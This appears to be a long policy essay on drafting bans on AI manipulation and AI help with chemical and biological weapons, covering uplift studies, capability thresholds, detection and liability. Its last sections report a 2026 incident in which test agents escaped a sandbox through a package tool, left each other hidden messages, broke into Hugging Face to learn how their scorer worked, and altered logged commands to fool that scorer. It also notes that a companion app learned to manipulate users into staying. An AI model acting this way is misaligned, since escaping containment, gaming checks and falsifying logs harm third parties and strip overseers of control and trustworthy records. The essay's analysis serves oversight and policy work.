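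The Commission interprets "purposefully" as covering techniques that objectively aim to undermine free choice, even if no human intended that. In one of its examples, a provider offers a chatbot to keep people healthy, but it exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some of them to obey and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions. It doesn't apply if the manipulation was incidental and the provider did take such precautions.

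To judge whether a technique impairs decisions, an authority normally considers its likely effect on an average member of the group it targets. If a chatbot adapts to each user, that average may be meaningless, so the authority can consider the effect on a particular person instead. A few bruises wouldn't normally count as significant harm. Harm is more likely to be significant if it is severe, lasting or widespread, or if it affects vulnerable people.

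Point (b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because people with these vulnerabilities may be less able to make one or to resist pressure. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky climbing and software that targets poor districts with advertisements for predatory loans. Loneliness doesn't count as a social situation, since anyone can feel it, though exploiting it may still fall under point (a).

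### The trouble with proving harm

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised the harm test, warning that harm can accumulate without any single event serious enough to cross a threshold. Legislators later extended the ban to cover harm to groups and unintended effects, and the Commission now counts cumulative harm. But harm that builds up slowly is still hard to trace to its source.

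*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) applies the Act's final wording to the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023, after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The chatbot had reportedly reinforced his despair about the climate, and his widow believes he would still be alive without it. An authority would have to separate the chatbot's influence from his existing mental distress. The company could also argue that his death was against its interests, because it wanted to keep his attention.

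*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) criticises the ban's use of "purposefully", which it reads as requiring absolute proof of a manipulative purpose. That reading is hard to reconcile with a ban that covers effects as well as objectives, and the Commission says outright that intent isn't necessary. But its guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company could still make this argument. *Beyond Accuracy* also argues that the ban misses answers that are accurate but misleading. The guidelines suggest otherwise, citing a ruling by the EU's highest court that accurate information can mislead consumers through how it is presented. The hotel's assistant might therefore be using a deceptive technique, though one overpriced room is unlikely to amount to significant harm.

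The objection about causation is stronger. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the provider couldn't foresee or control, such as depression caused by events in a user's personal life. Many lonely users go through such events. An authority would probably do better to rely on the words "reasonably likely". It could use tests and large numbers of conversations to show that a system pushes vulnerable people towards harm, without having to prove what caused one death.

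### Texas and the intent test

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) contains a much shorter ban, in force since 1 January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.

Under the Texas ban, the state doesn't have to prove a hidden technique, an impaired decision or any harm. A chatbot built to recruit arsonists would break the law even if it argued openly and persuaded nobody. But the state must prove what the developer or deployer intended. Eliza's makers apparently wanted to offer an engaging companion, so the Texas ban probably wouldn't have covered them, though the EU's might have.

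Enforcement is also more lenient than in the EU. Only the attorney general, not victims, can sue under this law, and a company first has 60 days to correct a violation. The penalty is at most $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected and $200,000 for one it couldn't, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. The law presumes that the company used reasonable care until the state shows otherwise. A developer also isn't liable merely because someone else used its system in a forbidden way.

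The original bill, Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149*, proposed a second ban under a heading about circumventing informed decision-making. It would have forbidden AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices. The enacted chapter has no such section, so it leaves most commercial manipulation to ordinary consumer law.

An intent test works well when a criminal builds a tool to do harm, but it works badly when a system learns to manipulate people as a way of keeping them engaged, because the company can truthfully say that it never asked for the manipulation.

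### What the experiments measured

Researchers have tested AI persuasion most thoroughly in politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated their agreement with statements on British political issues before and after a conversation with a model trying to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). These figures imply that a conversation moved opinions by roughly 10 points and a message by roughly 7. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so the results don't show what months of daily contact would do.

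According to Akbulut and colleagues, the same research found that factual detail made models more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual had only a small effect. Experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland also suggested that facts and evidence make models more persuasive. But an earlier study found that messages tailored to a reader's psychology were significantly more persuasive, so the effect of personalisation is still disputed.

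Akbulut and colleagues set out to measure whether the models manipulated anyone, which none of the above tells us. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant first gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, and the others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

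In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers asked for them, and in 8.8% when they didn't. The two conditions did not differ significantly in how often the model changed opinions, and both were more effective than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less opinion change, and maligning other groups with more, but these correlations don't show that the tactics caused either result.

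The model had its largest effects on investment decisions and its smallest on health. For supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference. Results also varied by country, and Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company therefore can't assume that a test result from one domain or country holds in another.

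The study has important limits. The investments and supplements were fictitious, and for ethical reasons participants could not be exposed to real harm. The researchers recorded opinions right after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted. They didn't study companionship, where a user may talk to the same system for years. Their measure of success counts every change of mind, including those that good arguments produced.

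This makes manipulation harder for an authority to prove. A transcript full of guilt trips shows that a technique was used, but not that it worked. A survey can show that people changed their minds, though some of them may have done so rationally. The authority needs both kinds of evidence, and neither predicts the other well.

Companies also address manipulation in different kinds of documents. Google reported results on harmful manipulation for Gemini 3 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework, which can delay a release. Akbulut and colleagues also cite OpenAI's Model Spec and Meta's model card for Llama 3 as referring to manipulation or related ideas. A model specification describes how a model should behave, and a model card reports its characteristics and test results. Neither normally sets a level of manipulative ability at which the company must withhold a model.

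### Proposals to ban superhuman persuasion

Participants in The Future Society's Athens Roundtable in London also discussed a ban on deploying systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities based on behavioural targeting or psychological profiling. This capability ban would bar a system from public release if it could shift beliefs, or create attachments such as romantic feelings, on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of users.

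The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives a narrower example. It would prohibit deploying systems whose persuasive abilities "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and that are used to manipulate large populations simultaneously. The campaign classes this as a ban on a use, although the first condition describes a capability.

That half may already do little to narrow the ban. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. Whether a deployment was lawful would then depend almost entirely on the terms "manipulate" and "large populations", neither of which the campaign defines.

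The Athens wording has the opposite problem. It covers only models that use targeting, so if facts persuade better than profiling does, it could miss an extraordinarily persuasive model. Removing the targeting condition would extend the ban to any model that explains things very well.

### A companion that won't say goodnight

Suppose a widower talks to a companion app every evening. When he types goodnight, it replies that it will be lonely without him and asks about his wife. He stays until two in the morning, sleeps badly and gradually stops seeing his friends. The company trained the system to prolong conversations, and the system learned to do so with replies like this one, which nobody at the company wrote.

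A drafter could try to stop this with any of the four types of ban.

| Type of ban | Wording | The companion app | A therapist's or teacher's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No AI system may be able to make a user emotionally dependent on it. | Unlawful | Probably unlawful too |
| Behaviour | No AI system may use guilt, fear or false claims to stop a user from ending a conversation. | Unlawful | Lawful if it lets people leave |
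| Use | No company may use an AI system to prolong conversations by exploiting loneliness or another weakness. | Unlawful if the company's aim is provable | Lawful |
| Outcome | No AI system may cause serious psychological harm by making a user dependent on it. | Unlawful if an authority can prove harm and its cause | Lawful unless it causes such harm |

The outcome ban has the same weakness as Article 5, because the company can blame the widower's troubles on his bereavement. The behaviour ban is the easiest to test, because an inspector can pose as a lonely user, say goodnight a thousand times and count how often the app pleads with him to stay. But the company could replace the pleading with something the ban doesn't mention, such as a story that always breaks off at the exciting part.

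The use ban also covers this example, and the company's records would be the main evidence. If managers compared several replies and kept the one that held lonely users longest, their aim is fairly clear. But if they only rewarded long conversations, they could say they never targeted loneliness. The drafter can address this by also forbidding a company to keep running a system once it knows, or should know, that the system exploits such weaknesses.

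Existing law is less clear about the app. The Texas ban doesn't apply, because nobody intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. For Article 5(1)(a), the Commission gives an example of a companion app that the ban covers and one that it doesn't. The first makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The second uses human-like features to keep people engaged but isn't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The widower's app is somewhere between the two, and an authority might not be able to tell whether the ban covers it until he was much worse.

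### Why a capability ban catches the wrong tools

A therapy program has to earn a patient's trust, and a good tutoring program can get a bored child to try one more problem. Both need some of the skills that keep the widower awake. A capability ban would forbid those skills in any program, and developers that removed them would probably make their therapy and tutoring programs worse.

A use ban can distinguish these cases by purpose and consent. The Commission would allow a language course to use subliminal techniques if the course is open about them and learners freely consent. It also accepts such techniques in psychological treatment if the treatment follows medical standards and the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents. A capability ban can't make this distinction, because the model has the same ability whether or not anyone has consented.

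Supporters of a capability limit can reply that they are worried about mass persuasion. A therapist's tool talks to one patient who knows why it is there, while a popular assistant could nudge millions of voters in the same week. Each conversation might look harmless, and the pattern might become visible only after an election that would be hard to rerun. A use ban would then come too late, particularly if the company had hidden its purpose. Several Athens participants added that psychological effects are often delayed and vary between people, so regulators who wait for quantified evidence may never act.

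They also suggested measuring the capability by comparing how well people persuade alone, how well they persuade with an AI system's help and how well the system persuades by itself. A regulator could then restrict systems that exceed a set level.

This is a good argument for acting before the harm is proven, but a weaker one for an outright ban. The score would depend on the topic, the country and the people chosen for comparison, as the DeepMind results suggest, and it would count honest explanation as well as manipulation. Testers can't yet recognise a clear case of the forbidden capability, so graduated obligations with a stop condition are a better choice. The rules could require providers of widely used assistants to test political persuasion in each large market and monitor it after release. If it exceeded a set level, providers would have to restrict such conversations until they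 had adequate safeguards.

Hidden loyalty, one part of the Athens proposal, is ready for an outright ban. A system has hidden loyalty when it covertly serves its provider or deployer instead of its user, which participants regarded as a key sign of unacceptable persuasion. A law could forbid anyone to supply or run an AI system that advises people while concealing whose interests it has been set up to favour. This would not hinder the work of therapists or teachers, and investigators could look for evidence in instructions, training data and contracts without measuring how persuasive the system was.

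## Worked example: help with chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological weapons are already illegal almost everywhere. A ban on AI help with them is therefore easier to agree on than a ban on manipulation, but it may add little to existing law, so a drafter should start with what that law covers.

### Assistance under existing law

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to "assist, encourage or induce" others to acquire these weapons. The chemical convention forbids helping anyone, while the equivalent article of the biological convention mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. Companies are bound by national law, and since 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every country to outlaw attempts by private groups to get these weapons, including taking part as an accomplice.

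National laws have gaps too. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly help anyone, in any way, to make a chemical weapon. The biological weapons statute covers knowing help only when it goes to a foreign state or an organisation. If a company's model helped a lone attacker make a biological weapon, prosecutors would probably have to rely on the general law on accomplices.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, has published papers that disagree about whether the biological convention can cope with AI. *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that the convention adapts well because it defines weapons by intent instead of listing pathogens. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) argues that technology is outpacing the definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum". The first paper is more convincing about pathogens. But advice isn't a biological agent, so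 the definition doesn't settle whether a company that supplied only advice has broken the law.

Several participants in The Future Society's London roundtable wanted international courts to interpret the existing treaties as covering AI, because a new treaty might be weaker. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, notes that governments wrote these agreements for state weapons programmes, while the relevant abilities have spread to universities, start-ups and contract laboratories. A court ruling could oblige a government to act against AI help with these weapons, but prosecutors would still need a national law making that help a crime.

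That offence usually depends on what the company knew and intended. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioner's guide to American criminal law, explains that an accomplice must normally intend the crime to succeed, and contrasts two prosecutions. Managers of the advertising site Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past moderators, and several later pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. A company that offers all its customers the same general-purpose model looks much more like FedEx.

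A company could also face charges for recklessness. Just Security suggests that this might happen if a developer received repeated, credible warnings that its model was helping with a specific and imminent harm, and still refused to adopt feasible safeguards. Recklessness is hard to prove, and a jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fatal fire in one of its Pinto cars. A separate American law forbids giving someone information about making a weapon of mass destruction if the provider knows that the recipient intends to use it for a violent federal crime. But a company that sees only a series of alarming questions may not know what the customer intends.

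Existing law therefore covers the attacker and anyone who deliberately helps, but mostly not a company that carelessly releases a dangerous model. A new ban would add most by covering such releases. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the US government to clarify liability for biological harms through an accreditation and certification programme.

### What uplift studies have found

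In a typical uplift study, one group uses an AI system, another uses only the internet, and graders compare the results without knowing which group produced which work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this kind in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

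Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

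With only nine people finishing the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rate they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, combine the tasks into one project or make a weapon. An attacker would have to do all of this, although a model might help with some of it.

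*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. Both studies used models from about the same time, so the tasks probably explain most of the difference. Copying a correct answer from a screen is much easier for a novice than learning to handle living cells. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests people will get more out of the same models with practice.

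The gap between computer and laboratory work may also be narrowing. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded experts on computer-based biosecurity tasks, and one wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that hands-on knowledge was never as strong a barrier as safety assessments assume. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, though a single success doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

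Most trials recruit novices, who may not be the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A model could therefore pass a test with novices and still be dangerous when used by a biology graduate.

### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both use one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one mainly for help with new weapons. OpenAI's definitions come from its April 2025 framework.

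| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: it could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons |
| OpenAI | High: it gives such a person meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Critical: it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no people |

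The distinction makes sense because the two kinds of weapon pose different risks. The worry with known weapons is that many more people could make them. Few people have the talent to make a novel weapon, but the result could be worse because nobody would have a vaccine or detector ready.

In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its models as High as a precaution, without proof that they were. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In its September system card, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed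 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

Anthropic reworded the higher threshold before it assessed Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the new version, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. This change seems to raise the threshold, though Anthropic calls it a clarification. A model that made a competent team much more dangerous could now fall below the threshold, and Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 nearly fits such a model.

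### What "substantial" would mean in numbers

A ban on "substantial uplift" needs a numerical threshold that a tester can check. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), of Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, offer one in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks on paper, with or without an unreleased model, and had experts grade the plans. They counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its scale and the rise was statistically significant, both when the model helped write a plan from scratch and when it helped revise one.

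Only plans for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and when the researchers retested the model, it no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' opinions of what would have happened.

The 10% rule works badly for rare events. By the experts' lowest average estimate, a biological plan made with AI had a 7% chance of leading to the weapon's release. Even a rise from zero to 7% would have missed the threshold of ten percentage points on that score. Yet few people would call the change immaterial if 7% of attackers succeeded where none had before. A plan could still have met the standard on another score, such as the accuracy of one step.

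Defining "substantial" as a doubling of the success rate has the opposite problem, because a doubling is hard to detect. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Hong's trial, a study needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual significance level. That is about four times as many as Hong's trial had. If only 1% succeed without AI, each group needs about 2,300 people.

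A more practical rule would use harmless laboratory tasks and put the burden of proof on the developer. For example, the developer might have to show that its model raises the share of people who complete the tasks by no more than ten percentage points. Hong's results are consistent with anything from a decrease of about ten points to an increase of seven, so those models would have met a ten-point limit but not a five-point one. The regulator would also need to test people with some training and choose tasks that some of them can finish.

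The comparison group matters as much as the number. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared help from the company's new model with help from Kimi K3, which was already available, to estimate how much risk the release would add. Reflection warns that the results aren't statistically significant. A baseline of available models rises as rivals release new ones. OpenAI avoids this by comparing with the tools of 2021, and a law should also use a fixed date.

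### Three possible entries

A list of prohibited practices could include any of these entries:

- a capability ban: no AI model may give anyone substantial uplift towards a chemical or biological weapon
- a release ban: no one may release a model that can foreseeably give such uplift, unless it has safeguards that reliably prevent it
- a use ban: no one may use an AI system to seek help with such a weapon, or knowingly give such help through one.

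| Case | Capability ban | Release ban | Use ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine researcher who needs a capable model | Loses the model | Can use it through vetted access | Can use it |
| Open-weight biology model | Unlawful if the uplift is substantial | Unlawful to publish if the uplift is substantial and foreseeable | Lawful to publish |
| Model whose filter somebody removes | Unlawful from the start | Developer in breach if the removal was foreseeable | Remover in breach only if they knowingly help with a weapon |

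The vaccine researcher has to understand how a virus infects people and escapes their immune systems, and an attacker would like to know the same things. The capability ban takes the model away from both. The ban might already cover the leading models, since Anthropic's lower threshold describes much the same thing as substantial uplift.

The release ban can treat the two differently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Vetting takes effort, but the alternative is a filter that also stops honest work. When it launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic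 loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. Anthropic kept the blocks on virology and toxicology work that could also help an attacker, so the vaccine researcher would probably still have to apply for Mythos.

**The open-weight biology model.** Most biological AI tools are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many are specialised programs for trained scientists, so a trial with novices would be a poor test of them. As with open-weight image models, the developer can't control what people do with their copies, so the release ban would stop publication of any such tool that failed the uplift test. The loss to research would be real, but it is easier to justify here than for self-replication, because a single engineered outbreak could kill a great many people. Tools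 could still be published freely if they passed the test with their safeguards removed and trained people using them.

If someone removes a model's filter, the developer's responsibility depends largely on how easy that was. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible weapons uses despite the safeguards. A developer could hardly claim that such a failure was unforeseeable. The use ban does not cover a hobbyist who removes the filter because he dislikes censorship and then posts the modified model online. A drafter could close this gap by also forbidding anyone to supply a model after knowingly removing its weapons safeguards.

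A filter can work "reliably" even if it sometimes fails, because an attacker needs many answers. Suppose a provider detects each dangerous request half the time and closes the account the first time it does. The chance that 20 such requests all get through is about one in a million (0.5²⁰). The real chance is higher, because a trick that gets past the filter once will probably work again, and an attacker can open new accounts. Regulators should therefore test safeguards against persistent attackers over whole projects, not with single questions.

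The best choice is to adopt the use ban without exceptions and add the release ban for models above the measured level of uplift. The use ban places no burden on honest people and fills gaps in national laws on assistance. The release ban applies to careless companies, which those laws mostly don't cover. It should also cover models a developer runs internally, with an exemption for sealed tests, because an employee can be an attacker.

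### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets forbidden advice still needs materials. Companies make DNA to order, and requiring them to check each order would work whichever AI model the customer had used. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, proposes screening every order longer than 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Suppliers would have to verify their customers and report those who failed the checks. The Johns Hopkins submission that discussed liability also asked the government to release its updated screening framework.

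Screening would complement a ban well, because an attacker would have to get past both. But the two aren't fully independent, because AI could also help an attacker evade screening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have beaten the median expert on a test of doing so. Screening also does nothing about chemicals, or about pathogens that an attacker takes from nature, so it can't replace the other rules.

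### The dispute over an agreement

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on this subject disconnected from reality. He thinks governments would first need to share a sense of the danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that they must deal with it. The talks would also need to have few participants. He believes China and Russia are unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and that China might join talks only to slow American companies. He would rather supplement existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

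Lewis also doubts the danger, arguing that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI doesn't change this. But he overstates how rarely people have used them. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War. The risk of infection also deters attackers less if they are willing to die.

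Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Hawaii, is more hopeful about cooperation on open-source biology models, because they belong to no single state and threaten every state. This argument addresses Lewis's first condition well but doesn't meet his second, since governments can share a fear without agreeing on what to do.

In September 2025, President Trump made a different proposal, telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". NTI also welcomed it. Experts doubted that AI could solve the basic problem that the same equipment makes medicines and weapons. Fluegel still wanted diplomats to treat the speech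 as a political opening after decades of American reluctance, and to start with easier uses of AI, such as searching public information for signs of secret programmes.

By December 2025, the administration hadn't followed up on its proposal. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that governments had not yet used AI tools for reporting under the convention, although such tools could flag inconsistencies in a country's reports. The proposal also concerns using AI to check on governments, not limiting the help AI gives attackers, so even if it succeeded, it could leave AI companies free to release whatever they liked.

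A country can adopt the three entries on its own, without a new treaty on AI and biological weapons. Lewis is probably right that such a treaty is out of reach for now. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could also record a shared understanding that their duty to prevent these weapons includes preventing AI systems from helping private attackers. That would still require consensus, but governments would be applying a ban they have already accepted.

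## Detecting a breach and penalising it

A country that bans a dangerous AI practice, such as helping with weapons, still has to find out when somebody breaks the rule. Most ways of doing this depend on the company that might be breaking it.

| Method | What it can see | Who runs it today | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | What a model can do under test | Developers, sometimes with government institutes | Abilities nobody tested for, and often models that stay internal |
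| Monitoring in use | What a model actually does | Providers | Copies on other people's machines |
| Incident reports | Failures the company knows about | Developers, who report to governments | Whatever the company hasn't noticed or needn't report |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know and managers don't disclose | Individual employees | Whatever staff don't know or are afraid to report |
| Outside audits | Internal records and models | Nonprofits and private firms | Whatever the company puts out of scope |
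| Checks on chips and data centres | Large training runs | Nobody yet, for an AI treaty | What a finished model does |

American developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test models before release, and they also work with the UK AI Security Institute, according to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*. These partnerships are voluntary. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the official evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings. An institute that found a forbidden capability could warn the developer but usually couldn't stop the release.

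Incident reports may not alert a regulator until a safeguard has failed completely. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists protecting them as a means of verification, and warns that companies' own reports don't replace outside checks. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But few people work with the most sensitive models, so few can report problems with them. For example, only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

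### When a test is wrong

As an illustration, suppose a regulator tests 100 models, and 2 of them have a banned capability. The test catches 90% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, the test correctly flags 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 models and wrongly flags 98 × 0.05 = 4.9, so only about 27% of the flagged models have the banned capability.

If every flag led to an automatic ban, nearly three-quarters of the banned models would be lawful. Lawful models outnumber the others so heavily that even a small error rate means most flags fall on lawful models. If 20 of the 100 models had the capability, about 82% of the flags would be correct.

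If a second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated, about 87% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. However, requiring two failures would let 19% of the dangerous models through instead of 10%. Two real tests would also tend to be wrong about the same models, so the second would add less than this calculation suggests.

A first flag should therefore pause the release and start a closer examination, and the ban should apply only if the examination confirms the result. Where a single miss would be intolerable, the pause could last until the developer shows that the flag was wrong. A pass is stronger evidence than a flag, since only about 1 in 470 unflagged models would have the capability. But a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, so a pass is less reassuring than this figure suggests.

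### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents in sealed environments, without the safeguards and automatic review it uses for its products. The agents could install software through a program called Artifactory. They used Artifactory to leave each other messages, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. OpenAI describes the following warnings in its technical report.

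| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to a test and decided the run needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded Artifactory, and investigators found they had gained administrator access | Took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
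| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Didn't yet know |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. Responders found in June that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. The monitoring raised the alarm two weeks before the break-in, so a rule on who must stop a test, and when, might have helped more than better monitoring.

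Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, its own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

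Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose model was behind it. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents only when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced. If the attacker had been a criminal with an open-weight model, nobody would have contacted Hugging Face, and a regulator might never have found out whom to penalise.

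### What the outside investigators established

At OpenAI's invitation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

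The agents also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found commands that differed from the ones the agent had run. These were small trials, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. An inspector who relies on a developer's logs therefore needs a copy that the agents can't alter.

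OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published account, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope, so METR could establish what the agents did but not whether the company had taken adequate precautions. A regulator would have to decide that under a ban with a safeguards condition. METR also acknowledges that it considered how its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, whereas a regulator with a legal right of access wouldn't need an invitation.

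Any rule for testing dangerous models should also cover government testers, because AI agents took nineteen unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. It alleges that the company broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safety practices and resisted the state's subpoenas. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only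 27 of these incidents.

The two sides differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says in its technical report that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

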